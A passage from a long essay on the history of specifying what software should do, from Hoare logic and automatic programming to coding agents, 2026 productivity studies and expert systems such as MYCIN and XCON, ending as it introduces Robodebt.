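The middle line is the program, which stores gross − deductions as "net". The lines in braces are claims about the numbers. Together, the three lines mean that if deductions are no greater than gross pay at the start, and the program finishes, then net pay will not be negative. One proves this by replacing "net" in the postcondition with the expression the program assigns to it. The result, gross − deductions ≥ 0, is the precondition rearranged. The proof covers every pair of numbers that meets the precondition and requires no tests.

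In a longer program, the postcondition of each step serves as the precondition of the next. A loop, which repeats some steps, also needs an **invariant**, a claim that is true before every round. For a loop that adds up a list of wages, the invariant is that the total equals the sum of the wages read so far. This is true at the start, when the total is 0 and the program has read nothing. If each round adds the next wage to the total, the claim stays true, so when the list runs out, the total must be the sum of all the wages.

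Hoare's rules also allow a proof of this program:

```
{ gross ≥ deductions }
net := 0
{ net ≥ 0 }
```

The payroll program pays everyone nothing, yet it meets the specification. The postcondition should have been net = gross − deductions, but even that wouldn't establish whether the firm had made the right deductions. *Hints on Programming Language Design* (Hoare, 1973) describes deciding what a program should do, and stating it precisely, as the first and very difficult part of design.

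### The dispute over program proofs

Some computer scientists hoped in the 1970s that proofs would replace much of testing. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that this would never happen, because a proof convinces mathematicians only after colleagues have read it, retold it and used it in their own work. Alfred Kempe's proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before another mathematician found the flaw. They thought nobody would give the same attention to a proof about a 300-line program, which might run to 20,000 lines and contain no interesting ideas.

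De Millo and colleagues also thought that the examples researchers had proved correct were nothing like real software. The payroll of the French national railway needed more than 3,000 pay rates, including different ones for uphill and downhill. Specifications like that could change daily, and nobody had verified a business system that printed real pay cheques. Their most basic objection was that people's requirements are informal and a program is formal, so no proof can cover the step from one to the other.

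*Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979) printed readers' replies in Communications of the ACM. One reader, Richard Hill, who worked for a subsidiary of the market research firm A.C. Nielsen, considered mistakes in the specification much more serious than bugs. Neither tests nor proofs can detect these mistakes, because the program does exactly what the specification requires. Hill cited a survey of 69 data-processing departments, which spent almost half their working hours maintaining and improving existing systems. Of that time, 40% went to improvements that users had requested and only 17% to emergency fixes and routine debugging. The survey didn't separate requirements that had been wrong all along from those that had changed, so it only partly supports Hill's point.

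Joshua Turner of the insurer Penn Mutual Life pointed out that a program can check code against a specification only if the specification is in a form the computer can read. An automatic verifier would therefore only compare one piece of code with another, and both could misstate what the customer wanted.

Leslie Lamport defended proofs in the same set of letters, writing that a general election couldn't decide whether a theorem was correct. He also noted that the journal's rules for publishing programs covered indentation and comments but didn't require anyone to show that a program worked. Commenting later on this *Letter to the Editor* (1979), he credited De Millo and colleagues with excellent observations but accused them of comparing sensible engineering with a version of verification that only its most naive supporters believed in.

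Nine years later, the philosopher James Fetzer reopened the argument in *Program verification* (1988). He accepted that one can prove things about an algorithm, which is a logical structure, but not about a program, which makes a physical machine do something. In *Editorial Process Verification*, published in Communications of the ACM, a group of researchers replied that Fetzer had misrepresented their goal and that they had never sought an absolute guarantee. Paulson (2025) takes a practical view of this gap in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*. Programmers assume that the hardware works and that other software translates their code correctly, and people who verify security systems usually assume that nobody can break the encryption. Each assumption needs attention, though not necessarily a proof. The net pay example assumes ordinary arithmetic, but on a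 computer a result can be too large to store in 32 bits.

In *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, Ladkin (2019) argued in a few lines against Fetzer that program verification is possible. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification, and every program meets a specification with no requirements. This is a good answer to Fetzer, but it also shows that "verified" means little to someone who hasn't seen the specification.

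De Millo and colleagues wrongly predicted that no verifier would ever approve a complex real-life program. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, written in about 8,700 lines of the programming language C. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines, and a computer checked them all, so its acceptance didn't depend on people wanting to read it. The objection about informal requirements has held up much better. A proof shows that a program matches its specification, but somebody still has to judge whether the specification describes what people wanted.

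Programming has depended on exact rules from the beginning, since a computer can't run a payroll until someone has settled what counts as greater pay. Programmers have checked their work for just as long, but how thoroughly has varied enormously, and their checks have rarely covered everything they cared about. The history almost completely supports the claim about steps, but it supports the claim about checks only in the weaker sense that tests caught mistakes in steps somebody had already written. Even in test-driven development, where the test comes first, a programmer still has to work out how to pass it.

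## Did tools that write programs remove the need to say exactly what is wanted?

Much of a programmer's own work is clerical, and programmers have tried to automate it for as long as they have had computers. Babbage had the idea even earlier. In a note from July 1836, quoted in Knuth and Trabb Pardo's *The Early Development of Programming Languages* (1976), he imagined that the punched cards controlling a calculating engine might make it punch more cards.

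In the 1940s Saul Gorn, who worked at an American army proving ground, wrote a paper called "Is Automatic Programming Feasible?" and concluded that it was. Programmers then punched instructions into paper tape and read the holes by eye. Gorn wanted them to write a short code such as CLA and let the computer punch the right holes. Programmers now call such a tool an assembler, and nobody considers using one automatic programming. Parnas (1985) tells this story in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* and adds that people later applied the term to languages such as FORTRAN. He thought automatic programming had always been "a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language than was then available".

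| Tool | Promise | What people stopped writing | What they still had to state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assemblers, from the 1940s | The computer prepares its own tape | Numeric codes and patterns of holes | Every machine instruction, in order |
| FORTRAN, 1957 | Scientists write formulas | Machine instructions and memory addresses | The formulas, the order of steps, the size of each table and the layout of the printout |
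| COBOL, 1960 | Business programs read like English and run on any make of computer | Instructions tied to one machine | Every calculation and exception, and the size of every field |
| Fourth-generation languages, 1970s and 1980s | Office staff produce their own reports and screens | The steps for finding, sorting and displaying records | Which records to use and what each heading means |
| Computer-aided software engineering, 1980s | Diagrams become working systems | Some of the code, and diagrams on paper | The data, rules and exceptions in the diagrams |

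### From formulas to screen painters

Cost was a major reason for wanting these tools. Herbert Benington presented *Production of Large Computer Programs* (1956) at a symposium in Washington where the other speakers' common goal was to produce instructions for less than a dollar a line. The following April, IBM released FORTRAN for its 704 computer. The translator, which turned FORTRAN into machine instructions, had taken about 18 person-years to write. Backus, in *Automatic Programming*, a paper from 1958, explains the language with examples like this one, which solves the equation A*x*² + B*x* + C = 0:

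```
ROOT = (-(B/2.0) + SQRTF((B/2.0)**2 - A*C))/A
```

SQRTF means square root, and two asterisks mean "to the power of". The translator produced instructions that halved B only once, although B/2.0 appears twice, and squared the result with a simple multiplication instead of a slower general routine. The programmer no longer had to think about these details, or about where the computer stored B. But most equations of this kind have two solutions, and the programmer chose one by putting a plus sign before the square root. The programmer also had to decide what should happen if A was zero.

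One firm that wrote programs for clients found that each working instruction cost about a quarter as much with FORTRAN as with an assembler. Backus put programming and debugging at half to three-quarters of the cost of solving a problem by the older method, so the saving would have cut the total by between 38% and 56%. People still had to formalise the calculation, but it took them much less work, which counts against a strong claim that the effort stayed the same.

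Business programs were harder. Backus warned in 1958 that the existing languages for them were often too rigid to describe what firms wanted. COBOL, which computer makers and American government agencies designed together, went further towards ordinary English:

```
SUBTRACT DEDUCTIONS FROM GROSS-PAY GIVING NET-PAY.
```

A payroll manager could read this line, but the programmer also had to declare how many digits each amount could have and whether it could be negative. If the programmer didn't declare that NET-PAY could be negative and someone's deductions exceeded their gross pay by $5, the program would record net pay of $5 instead of -$5.

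Fourth-generation languages took over narrower jobs more completely. Rich and Waters (1992), in *Approaches to Automatic Programming*, describe screen painters, which let an office worker draw a form as it should look. A generator then wrote the code to display the form and fetch the data. Someone who wanted March's meal expenses by department could ask for them in a few lines, but had to decide whether March meant the date of the meal or the date of the claim. Brooks (1986) noted in *No Silver Bullet* that people were routinely using spreadsheets and simple databases for jobs that had once needed a custom COBOL program.

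Computer-aided software engineering tools brought the analyst's diagrams into the computer as well. According to Wallich (1986), in *Software*, these tools spread from elite specialists to average developers in 1985. They could detect contradictions between diagrams, but two consistent diagrams could both omit a requirement such as overtime.

Parnas expected this pattern to continue. He wrote this while serving on a software panel for the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American plan to shoot down nuclear missiles, and submitted it with his resignation. He argued that if the input to an automatic programming system describes a method, then writing the input is programming. If it describes only the result, the system will usually produce a program too slow to be useful. Brooks agreed but allowed some exceptions, such as sorting. A few numbers describe a sorting problem, and programmers know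 many ways to solve it and have explicit rules for choosing among them, which is true of few office systems.

### The cocktail-party description

Charles Rich and Richard Waters had worked at MIT on the Programmer's Apprentice, a system meant to assist programmers without replacing them. They summed up the popular hope for automatic programming in a "cocktail party" description. In it, someone who knows only their own field writes a brief requirement, and a system with knowledge only of programming turns it into an efficient program. The system is supposed to work equally well in every field, without human help. Rich and Waters thought this hope rested on six myths.

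A tool can write a program from a short request only if it knows enough about the user's field to fill in what is missing, though some people assumed it wouldn't need that knowledge. When a large company wants a new accounting system, a manager starts with a short, vague request. An accountant expands it into detailed requirements, a systems analyst turns these into a specification, and a programmer writes the code. The accountant has some idea of what computers can do, and the analyst knows a good deal of accounting, so nobody who is ignorant of programming has to explain anything to someone who is ignorant of accounting.

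A second myth, that one system could serve everyone without help, followed from the first. Such a system would have to be an expert in every field, and Rich and Waters saw "no hint" that artificial intelligence was close to that. Every real tool therefore gave up part of the goal. New programming languages still needed programmers, screen painters covered one kind of job, and assistants left part of the work to people.

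The third myth was that a requirement can be complete. Rich and Waters took the example of a cash machine. The customer inserts a card, enters a password, chooses an account and selects an amount, and the machine pays it out. This description leaves out what appears on each screen, how the customer chooses between accounts, where the bank keeps the passwords, how it protects them from its own staff, and what the machine should do if someone has tampered with a card. A complete requirement would say how to handle every possible error by the customer, the machine, the bank's central computer and the lines between them. The bank also wants the program to be fast, easy to modify and cheap to build, but it can't say exactly how much of one it would trade for another until it knows what is possible.

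The short description doesn't mention deducting the money from the customer's account. No human programmer would leave that out, because everyone knows how banks work. Rich and Waters compared requirements to contracts, which work only if both sides act in good faith, since either can cheat without breaking the letter of the agreement. They concluded that an automatic programming system must try to satisfy the spirit of a requirement and make reasonable assumptions about everything the user didn't mention. A system that did only the minimum required would be useless, however carefully people wrote their requirements.

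Rich and Waters also rejected the idea that the user writes a requirement once and then waits for the program, because people start with a vague idea, change it when they see a first version, and want advice along the way. They imagined a conversation about a program that reads numbers written in base 8 and returns −1 if the text isn't a valid number. When the user asks for the program to accept minus signs, the system replies that −1 could now mean either a failure or a correct answer.

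The last two myths were that programming would disappear and that large programming projects would disappear. Spreadsheets had let office workers do without programmers, but anyone who maintained a complicated spreadsheet for years was doing much the same work as a programmer. If tools made programs cheaper, people would attempt bigger ones. Rich and Waters expected future tools to be more like vacuum cleaners than self-cleaning ovens, because users would get more done but still have plenty to do.

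They were equally doubtful about replacing requirements with examples, an idea that had caused excitement in the 1970s. For the base-8 program, the user might supply "42" with the answer 34, "56" with the answer 46, and "380" with the answer −1, since 8 isn't a digit in base 8. These examples don't show how to handle a plus sign, a leading zero or two numbers separated by a space. For realistic programs, choosing the right generalisation became unmanageably difficult. Users could add more examples, but they would need so many that writing a specification would be easier. Alternatively, the system's designers could restrict the programs it could produce. This was an early attempt to make the claim about checks true by letting a machine find steps that satisfied a set of tests, and by 1992 it had failed on anything large.

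### Deciding what to say

Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, divided the difficulties of software into two kinds. Accidental difficulties, such as having to write in machine code, come from the tools. Essential difficulties come from the interlocking rules and exceptions of the thing people are building. He thought the hard part of software was "deciding what to say, not saying it".

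If a tool eliminates a share *a* of the work and leaves the rest unchanged, a programmer can produce 1/(1 − *a*) times as much. Eliminating half the work doubles output, and a tenfold gain requires eliminating nine-tenths of it. Brooks used this arithmetic to argue that no single new tool would bring a tenfold gain within ten years, because he believed high-level languages had already removed most of the accidental work. His argument depends on how programmers divided their time, and he had no measurements of that.

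Clients make the essential part harder because, in Brooks's words, they "do not know what they want", and they have rarely thought about the problem in enough detail. Even asking for a system that works like the old manual one is too simple, because no client wants exactly that. Brooks recommended building a rough version early so that clients could react to it.

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argues that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding, which he calls their theory of the program, and that the code and documents are secondary. Someone who has this theory can explain how each part of the program relates to the world outside, why it is written as it is, and how best to change it when the world changes. Knowing how best to change it depends on seeing how a new demand resembles what the program already does.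 Naur thought that nobody could reduce such resemblances to rules, just as nobody could write rules for how faces or the tastes of wines resemble each other.

His main evidence was a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into machine code. Group A wrote a good one, which group B set out to extend for a slightly larger language. Group B had the full code and extensive documentation, and could ask for advice. In several major cases it proposed clumsy additions that would have ruined the design, although the documentation discussed the facilities it should have used. Members of group A spotted the problem at once and suggested simple solutions. Later programmers worked on the compiler without group A, and after about ten years their additions had made the original structure useless.

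Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that understands it breaks up, even if it keeps running, and that nobody can recover that understanding from documents alone. His two examples, a compiler and an industrial monitoring system, are thin support for such a strong claim. But if Naur was even partly right, a perfect specification would still leave out something the next programmer needs.

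### What coding agents changed

A coding agent is a language model that can read a project's files, edit them, run the tests and try again. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company where the share of code changes labelled as AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90% by April 2026.

Two of Rich and Waters's doubts no longer apply to agents. In 1992 they described conversation in natural language as "far beyond the current abilities" of artificial intelligence, but people now instruct agents in ordinary sentences. They also saw no prospect of a system with expert knowledge of every field. One language model can now discuss bookkeeping, banking and medicine as well as write code, so it can fill in much of what a brief request omits. Rich and Waters said any system that programs from brief requests would need this kind of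 background knowledge. An agent asked to program a cash machine, for example, will normally write code that deducts each withdrawal from the account, even if the request doesn't mention it.

Their point about completeness still holds. An agent may be able to program a typical cash machine, but someone must tell it, or it must find in a file, that a particular bank wants to keep a card after two wrong passwords instead of three. The rule for teashop wages at Lyons, "pay whichever is greater", is an even better example because it sounds complete, yet its two readings gave the same worker 570 or 590 pence. An agent could write a correct program for either reading. If it doesn't ask which is meant, and nobody checks a case in which the two differ, the firm will pay wages under a policy that nobody there chose.

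The back-and-forth also continues, but each round is much faster. A client who once waited weeks for the kind of rough version Brooks described can now have one the same day and use it to discover what they meant. The client still has to decide what to build, which Brooks considered the essential part of the work, but can now do so faster.

### When a prompt becomes a program

Some developers now write the specification first and have an agent derive the code from it. Amazon's Kiro and GitHub's Spec Kit, both released in 2025, organise work this way. The developer describes a feature, and the agent drafts detailed requirements, then a technical design, then a list of tasks. The developer corrects each document before the agent starts on the code. A typical requirement might be "When a customer asks for more money than the account holds, the system shall refuse and show the balance." When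 the requirements change, the developer edits the documents and has the agent update the code.

Discussing OpenAI's published specification, Gonzalez objected that a sufficiently detailed description turns into code. Trojer adds in *The new interpreter*, a blog post from May 2026, that such code has all the ambiguities of natural language. Trojer starts from Karpathy's comparison of a language model to an interpreter, a program that runs other programs directly. If the prompt is now the program, developers ought to keep it under the same control as code, but most prompts are vague, and the same prompt can produce different code each time. Trojer would keep the whole record of a change, including the original idea, rejected proposals, tests and the final approval.

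The objection is right about the parts that have to be exact. To get 570 pence and not 590, someone must state which totals to compare, and that statement will be about as long as the code. But a specification for an agent needn't be equally exact throughout. Rich and Waters wanted a "wide-spectrum" language, in which people could be precise about some things and general about others, and they observed that English already is one. A developer can define the wages calculation to the penny and ask for "a clear error message" in the next line, whereas a FORTRAN programmer had to spell out both.

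A developer who uses an agent gives up instructions with a fixed meaning. A FORTRAN translator either rejected a faulty statement or translated it by known rules, so two programmers could work out what the same line would do. An agent fills gaps in its instructions with guesses, which may be sensible but may change from one run to the next. The developer can find these guesses only by reading the code or by writing a test that depends on them, and writing the test means specifying the missing part after all.

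### How much more software people produced

The company that He and colleagues studied has an unusually good record of how agents affected output. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling, within twelve months, the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues review before accepting it. The researchers had data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

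The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. But other things also changed at the company over that time. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they began using it, then subtracted the change among developers whose use of AI had stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level. About 12% came when a developer started using AI, and the rest built up with use. If AI also caused the changes that affected everyone at once, it could have raised output to as much as 2.09 times its earlier level.

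The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, even though a public target gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase in output. The estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, and the most productive may have used it most. The company also did not limit spending on AI tools, so He and colleagues regard their result as an upper bound for the industry.

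Pull requests are far from finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured several stages of production for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, then compared what the two did next. The figures below are for developers who used all three generations of tools: automatic completion, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone.

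| Measure | Increase |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases (versions issued to users) | 30% |

The drop was even steeper for just the agents that work alongside a programmer. Lines of code rose by 741%, but releases rose by only 20%. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to bottlenecks, since people still have to review the code, combine it and decide when to release it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that one can hardly replace the other. If we assume, for illustration, that code and human effort have equal weight at some stage and that human effort stays the same, doubling the code would raise output by 21%. Ten times as much code would raise it by 26%, which is about the most that any amount of code could achieve.

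Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose, but their total use in their first three months was no higher than that of earlier new apps. The apps may have been poor, or users may not have found them yet. The study didn't cover software that firms write for internal use, and it had only indirect evidence of quality. Its developers had chosen to adopt AI, as had those in the other study, so the matching reduces but doesn't eliminate the risk of a misleading comparison.

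Brooks would have expected both results from a tool that makes it much easier to express ideas in code. Neither team measured how long people spent deciding what the code should do, so the results don't show that this is the remaining bottleneck. Reviewing was certainly a bottleneck at the company, where pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers covered most of the pull requests that no human reviewed. The proportion of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which suggests that sudden failures didn't become more common but is weak evidence of how easy the code will be to change in five years.

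That was Naur's concern, and results from the company's older code hint that it still applies. Adopting AI raised developers' output by 44% in projects started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. Older projects contain more decisions whose reasons nobody wrote down, but they also use older technology, so either could explain the smaller gain. Meanwhile, in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers reported using AI to understand proposed changes or guide their review. An agent can read an entire project in minutes and give a plausible reason for almost any line. But unless someone recorded the real reason, the agent has to infer it from the code and documents, the same materials group B had before it asked group A.

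## What happened when experts' and officials' judgement was written down as rules?

Naur doubted that anyone could reduce a programmer's understanding to rules. Researchers at Stanford University tried to do this for much of the 1970s with doctors' understanding of infections. Their program, MYCIN, became one of the best-known early **expert systems**, which are programs that reason with if-then rules obtained by interviewing specialists. It recommended drugs for patients with serious infections, often before a laboratory had identified the cause.

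### One rule from MYCIN

An expert system keeps its rules, called the knowledge base, separate from the program that reasons with them, called the inference engine. MYCIN had about 200 rules when Shortliffe (1976), in *Details of the Consultation System*, described how it worked. In plainer words, rule 37 is:

```
IF    nobody has identified the organism for certain
and   it is gram-negative (a standard stain turns it pink)
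and   it is rod-shaped
and   it grows in oxygen
THEN  it probably belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae (0.8)
```

The Enterobacteriaceae are a family of bacteria that includes *E. coli*. MYCIN worked backwards from the question it had to answer. To determine an organism's family, it looked up every rule that could help, including rule 37, and checked the conditions. When it needed a fact that no rule could supply, it prompted the doctor for it. If the doctor typed WHY in reply, MYCIN displayed the rule that had led to the question.

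The 0.8 is a **certainty factor**, a number from −1 to 1. The researchers asked specialists how much more strongly they would believe the conclusion once they knew the conditions were true. For evidence in favour of a conclusion, the factor is roughly the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes:

CF = (P(*h* | *e*) − P(*h*)) / (1 − P(*h*))

Here P(*h*) is the probability of the conclusion before the evidence, and P(*h* | *e*) is the probability after it. If a doctor thinks there is a 50% chance that an organism belongs to the family, and the evidence raises this to 90%, the evidence has removed 0.4 of the 0.5 that was in doubt, so the factor is 0.8. A second rule with a factor of 0.5 would remove half of the remaining 0.2, for a total of 0.9. Two rules with factors of 0.1 give a total of only 0.19. MYCIN disregarded totals that didn't exceed 0.2, so these two rules alone couldn't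 put an organism on its list of suspects.

The numbers were less exact than this arithmetic suggests. The project's retrospective, *Major Lessons from This Work*, describes the attempt to justify them by probability theory as flawed. Specialists had combined how likely an organism was with how dangerous it would be to leave it untreated, and couldn't or wouldn't give separate figures. They needed only four or five levels of certainty, and changing a 0.7 to a 0.8 made little difference.

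MYCIN also lacked facts too obvious for a doctor to mention. When the computer scientist John McCarthy entered a male patient as the source of a sample of amniotic fluid, the program accepted the answer.

### The trial against doctors

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested the program on ten difficult cases of meningitis, which a doctor who didn't know MYCIN's methods chose from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, seven Stanford doctors and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged these prescriptions and the treatment each patient had actually received. The specialists didn't know who had prescribed what, or that one of the prescribers was a computer.

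| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases where most judges approved, out of 10 | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five Stanford specialists | 34 to 50 each (average 55.5%) | 3 to 5 each | 0 or 1 each |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
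| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN received only two more favourable ratings than the best specialist, so ten cases can't establish that it was better than the specialists, but they are reasonable evidence that it was about as good. Every prescriber worked from the same summaries, but somebody had already examined the patients and decided what to record, and the trial didn't test that part of a doctor's work.

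The judges often disagreed. In one case MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as four of the judges would have. The other four wanted a second drug as well until the laboratory identified the organism, and they rejected MYCIN's answer. Yu and colleagues could have avoided such disagreements by asking only whether a treatment would have worked against the organism the laboratory eventually found. But a doctor can pass that test by prescribing several powerful drugs at once. The county hospital's doctors had given two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough.

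No hospital adopted MYCIN, and the team stopped developing its medical rules in 1978 without ever trying it on the wards. A consultation required typing answers to 50 or 60 questions, some about results already stored on other computers in the same building. Doctors couldn't enter an important fact until the program asked about it. The software needed a kind of computer that hospitals didn't have, and it covered only a few infections. Doctors were also legally responsible for the treatment, and many preferred to phone a colleague. *Major Lessons from This Work* calls it naive to have expected adoption just because the need was real and the program performed well.

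### XCON and the cost of keeping rules current

Expert systems did better in a factory. Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker, let customers choose from hundreds of parts, so most of the systems it sold were unique. Its staff had to check that the parts in each order would work together, add any that were missing and decide where everything went. Digital had tried several times to write a conventional program for this and failed. McDermott, in *The Formative Years*, describes how he and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University succeeded with an expert system called R1, which Digital renamed XCON.

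The first version of XCON took about three person-months to build and could handle simple orders. McDermott then showed its output for harder orders to Digital's experts and wrote new rules whenever they found a mistake. Five months later XCON had three times as many rules. McDermott was surprised that special situations needed twice as many rules as the basic task.

In late 1979 six experts spent about 58 hours checking XCON's output for 50 recent orders. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and Digital put the program to work. People there expected that it would soon configure at least 90% of orders correctly, but between May and December 1980 staff reported problems with about 40%. The reports fell fairly evenly into five categories: incorrect rules, missing rules, wrong descriptions of parts, errors in the order as entered, and complaints that turned out to be mistaken. The first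 two categories suggest that the rules failed on roughly 16% of orders. The 50 test orders had been far too small a sample of what customers might ask for.

| Date | Rules | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | First demonstration |
| September 1979 | 750 | Experts had corrected its mistakes |
| June 1980 | 500 | McDermott's team had rewritten it and merged overlapping rules |
| December 1980 | 850 | It had new abilities, such as planning the layout of a room |
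| About 1984 | 2,500 | It covered all of Digital's VAX-11 computers made in the United States |
| 1987 | 6,200 | About half the rules were changing every year |

The figure for 1984 comes from *R1 And Beyond*, by Polit, a Digital employee who thought upkeep was probably the largest cost of an expert system. Digital planned a group of 12 people to look after XCON, and the group needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before it could manage alone. When *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reported the 6,200 rules, XCON still performed well but was becoming harder to change. If half the rules changed each year, about 60 changed each week. Digital developed a new language, RIME, and began rewriting XCON in it to make changes easier.

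The expense was apparently worth it. According to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95–98% accuracy and, by one estimate, was saving $25 million a year.

Much of XCON's upkeep came from the products, not from how it stored its knowledge. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues built a similar program for telephone equipment at AT&T, described in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (1993). They used a language that could detect many contradictions automatically, but some of their products changed almost as fast as Digital's, on a schedule the programmers didn't control. They also couldn't work out every rule from the equipment itself, because the marketing department had invented some of the rules.

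### Getting the rules out of people

Edward Feigenbaum, a leader of Stanford's research on these programs, gave the name "knowledge engineering" to the work of putting an expert's knowledge into a program. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977), he presented it as an art and illustrated it with programs for science and medicine. The slowest part of knowledge engineering became known as the **knowledge acquisition bottleneck**.

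A knowledge engineer interviewed a specialist, learned the field's vocabulary and drafted some rules. The engineer then ran the rules on a case and showed the specialist the result. When the specialist objected, the two worked out which circumstance the rules had missed, and the engineer added an exception and ran the case again. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* attributes much of the project's early success to how quickly Shortliffe did this, which let the doctors soon see the consequences of the rules they had stated at each meeting.

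The cases were essential because specialists found it much easier to criticise a particular answer than to state a complete rule. Digital's experts swore that they had told McDermott everything relevant to two parts of the job, but they were wrong. They could easily state much of what they had left out once a mistake reminded them of it, so that part wasn't tacit knowledge, which is what philosophers call know-how that people use but can't fully put into words.

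Programmers at Lyons had mainly used cases to catch errors in a finished specification. Here, cases also showed the engineer which rules were missing. This gives some support to the claim about checks, although a person still had to write every new rule.

The Stanford researchers tried to do without the engineer by building tools that let doctors correct rules themselves, but as a subject grew more complex, its experts seemed to have less time for the program. The researchers also considered having a program read medical journals, but simplifying the articles enough would have taken as much thought as writing the rules. When specialists disagreed about basic concepts, the best solution was to put one person in charge of the whole knowledge base.

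Later evidence suggests that adding a rule needn't be slow. *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011) analyses several years of logs from a company whose software lets experts add rules while a system is in use. The experts could add rules very quickly however large the knowledge base was, but they were still adding them years later.

The anthropologist Diana Forsythe spent years observing knowledge engineers in their laboratories, and thought some of the omissions came from the engineers' idea of work. In *The construction of work in artificial intelligence* (1993), she reported that engineers described their own jobs as solving problems and writing programs, but left out much of what she saw them do, such as attending meetings and keeping the computers running. They were similarly selective when they studied experts, usually interviewing one specialist away from the workplace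 and rarely watching anyone work, so they missed what the expert did with colleagues, paperwork and the telephone.

Forsythe connected this to a problem engineers called falling off the "knowledge cliff", in which a system that handles its usual cases well fails badly on a slightly different one. Her observations are good evidence of what the engineers overlooked, but they don't show that systems built by watching experts would have failed less often.

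Engineers generally considered the cliff a technical problem. In *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, a reply to Forsythe, Roy largely blames the restrictive languages in which engineers had to express knowledge. Any such language commits its users to certain kinds of object and ways of reasoning, whatever they believe about knowledge in general. The format of MYCIN's rules, for example, didn't distinguish a cause from a coincidence. In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) also note that programs reasoning from first principles were usually too slow for real problems. Practical systems relied on ready-made tactics instead, so they had little to fall back on in an unfamiliar case.

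An incident at Digital supports both Forsythe and the engineers. About a fifth of orders arrived with parts missing, and one of the main reasons for building XCON was to add them. In July 1980 a factory manager complained that the added parts made XCON's diagrams useless for those orders. The factory would assemble whatever it could from the parts ordered while someone asked the customer about the rest. Anyone who had watched the staff deal with a few incomplete orders would probably have noticed this practice. But once the manager had explained it, changing XCON took less than a month of one person's work.

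### A nationality law written as a program

Law seems to avoid the bottleneck, because legislators have already written the rules down. In 1986 Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues at Imperial College London tested this idea in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, which LIMSWiki's *Expert system* describes as a hallmark for later work on AI and law. The Act, passed in 1981, determines who is a British citizen. Its first rule looks roughly like this as a program:

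```
X is a British citizen if
    X was born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect
and Y is a parent of X
and Y was a British citizen or settled in the UK when X was born
```

The team used Prolog. In this language, a programmer states rules and the computer works backwards through them to check whether a conclusion follows, much as MYCIN did. The same text could therefore state the law and serve as the program that applied it.

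Other provisions were harder to translate. Under the Act, a newborn baby found abandoned in the UK counts as having been born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". The translators wrote this as "unless the program can prove the contrary", so the program's answer could change if someone later found the parents. They also had to revise rules they had already written, because later sections of the Act depended on when and under which section a person had become a citizen.

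The project showed that a computer could apply much of a real statute and identify which provisions led to each answer. But the Act requires applicants for citizenship to be "of good character", and the program could only ask its user whether they were. Even if the user answers yes, the decision is up to the Home Secretary.

The legal scholar Philip Leith objected that the project had confused the text of a statute with the law. In his view, judges, officials and lawyers settle what a rule means by arguing about cases, so a programmer who translates a section chooses an interpretation without the authority to do so. The word "settled" in the first rule is an example. The Act defines it partly by whether someone is "ordinarily resident" in the UK, and in 1982 Britain's highest court had to decide what those two words meant in a case about student grants.

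Kowalski and his colleagues accepted that people would have to judge vague terms, but thought a program could still help people draft laws and work through their consequences. That is a reasonable defence of a research project whose users can read its rules and reject its answers, but a much weaker defence of a government program that sends people bills.

### Robodebt

An if-then rule can be easy to follow and still be false. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* quotes one from Babylonian tablets catalogued by about 650 BC, under which a man who accidentally treads on a lizard and kills it will defeat his opponent. Robodebt, the Australian government's scheme for recovering welfare payments, relied on a rule that looked far more sensible.

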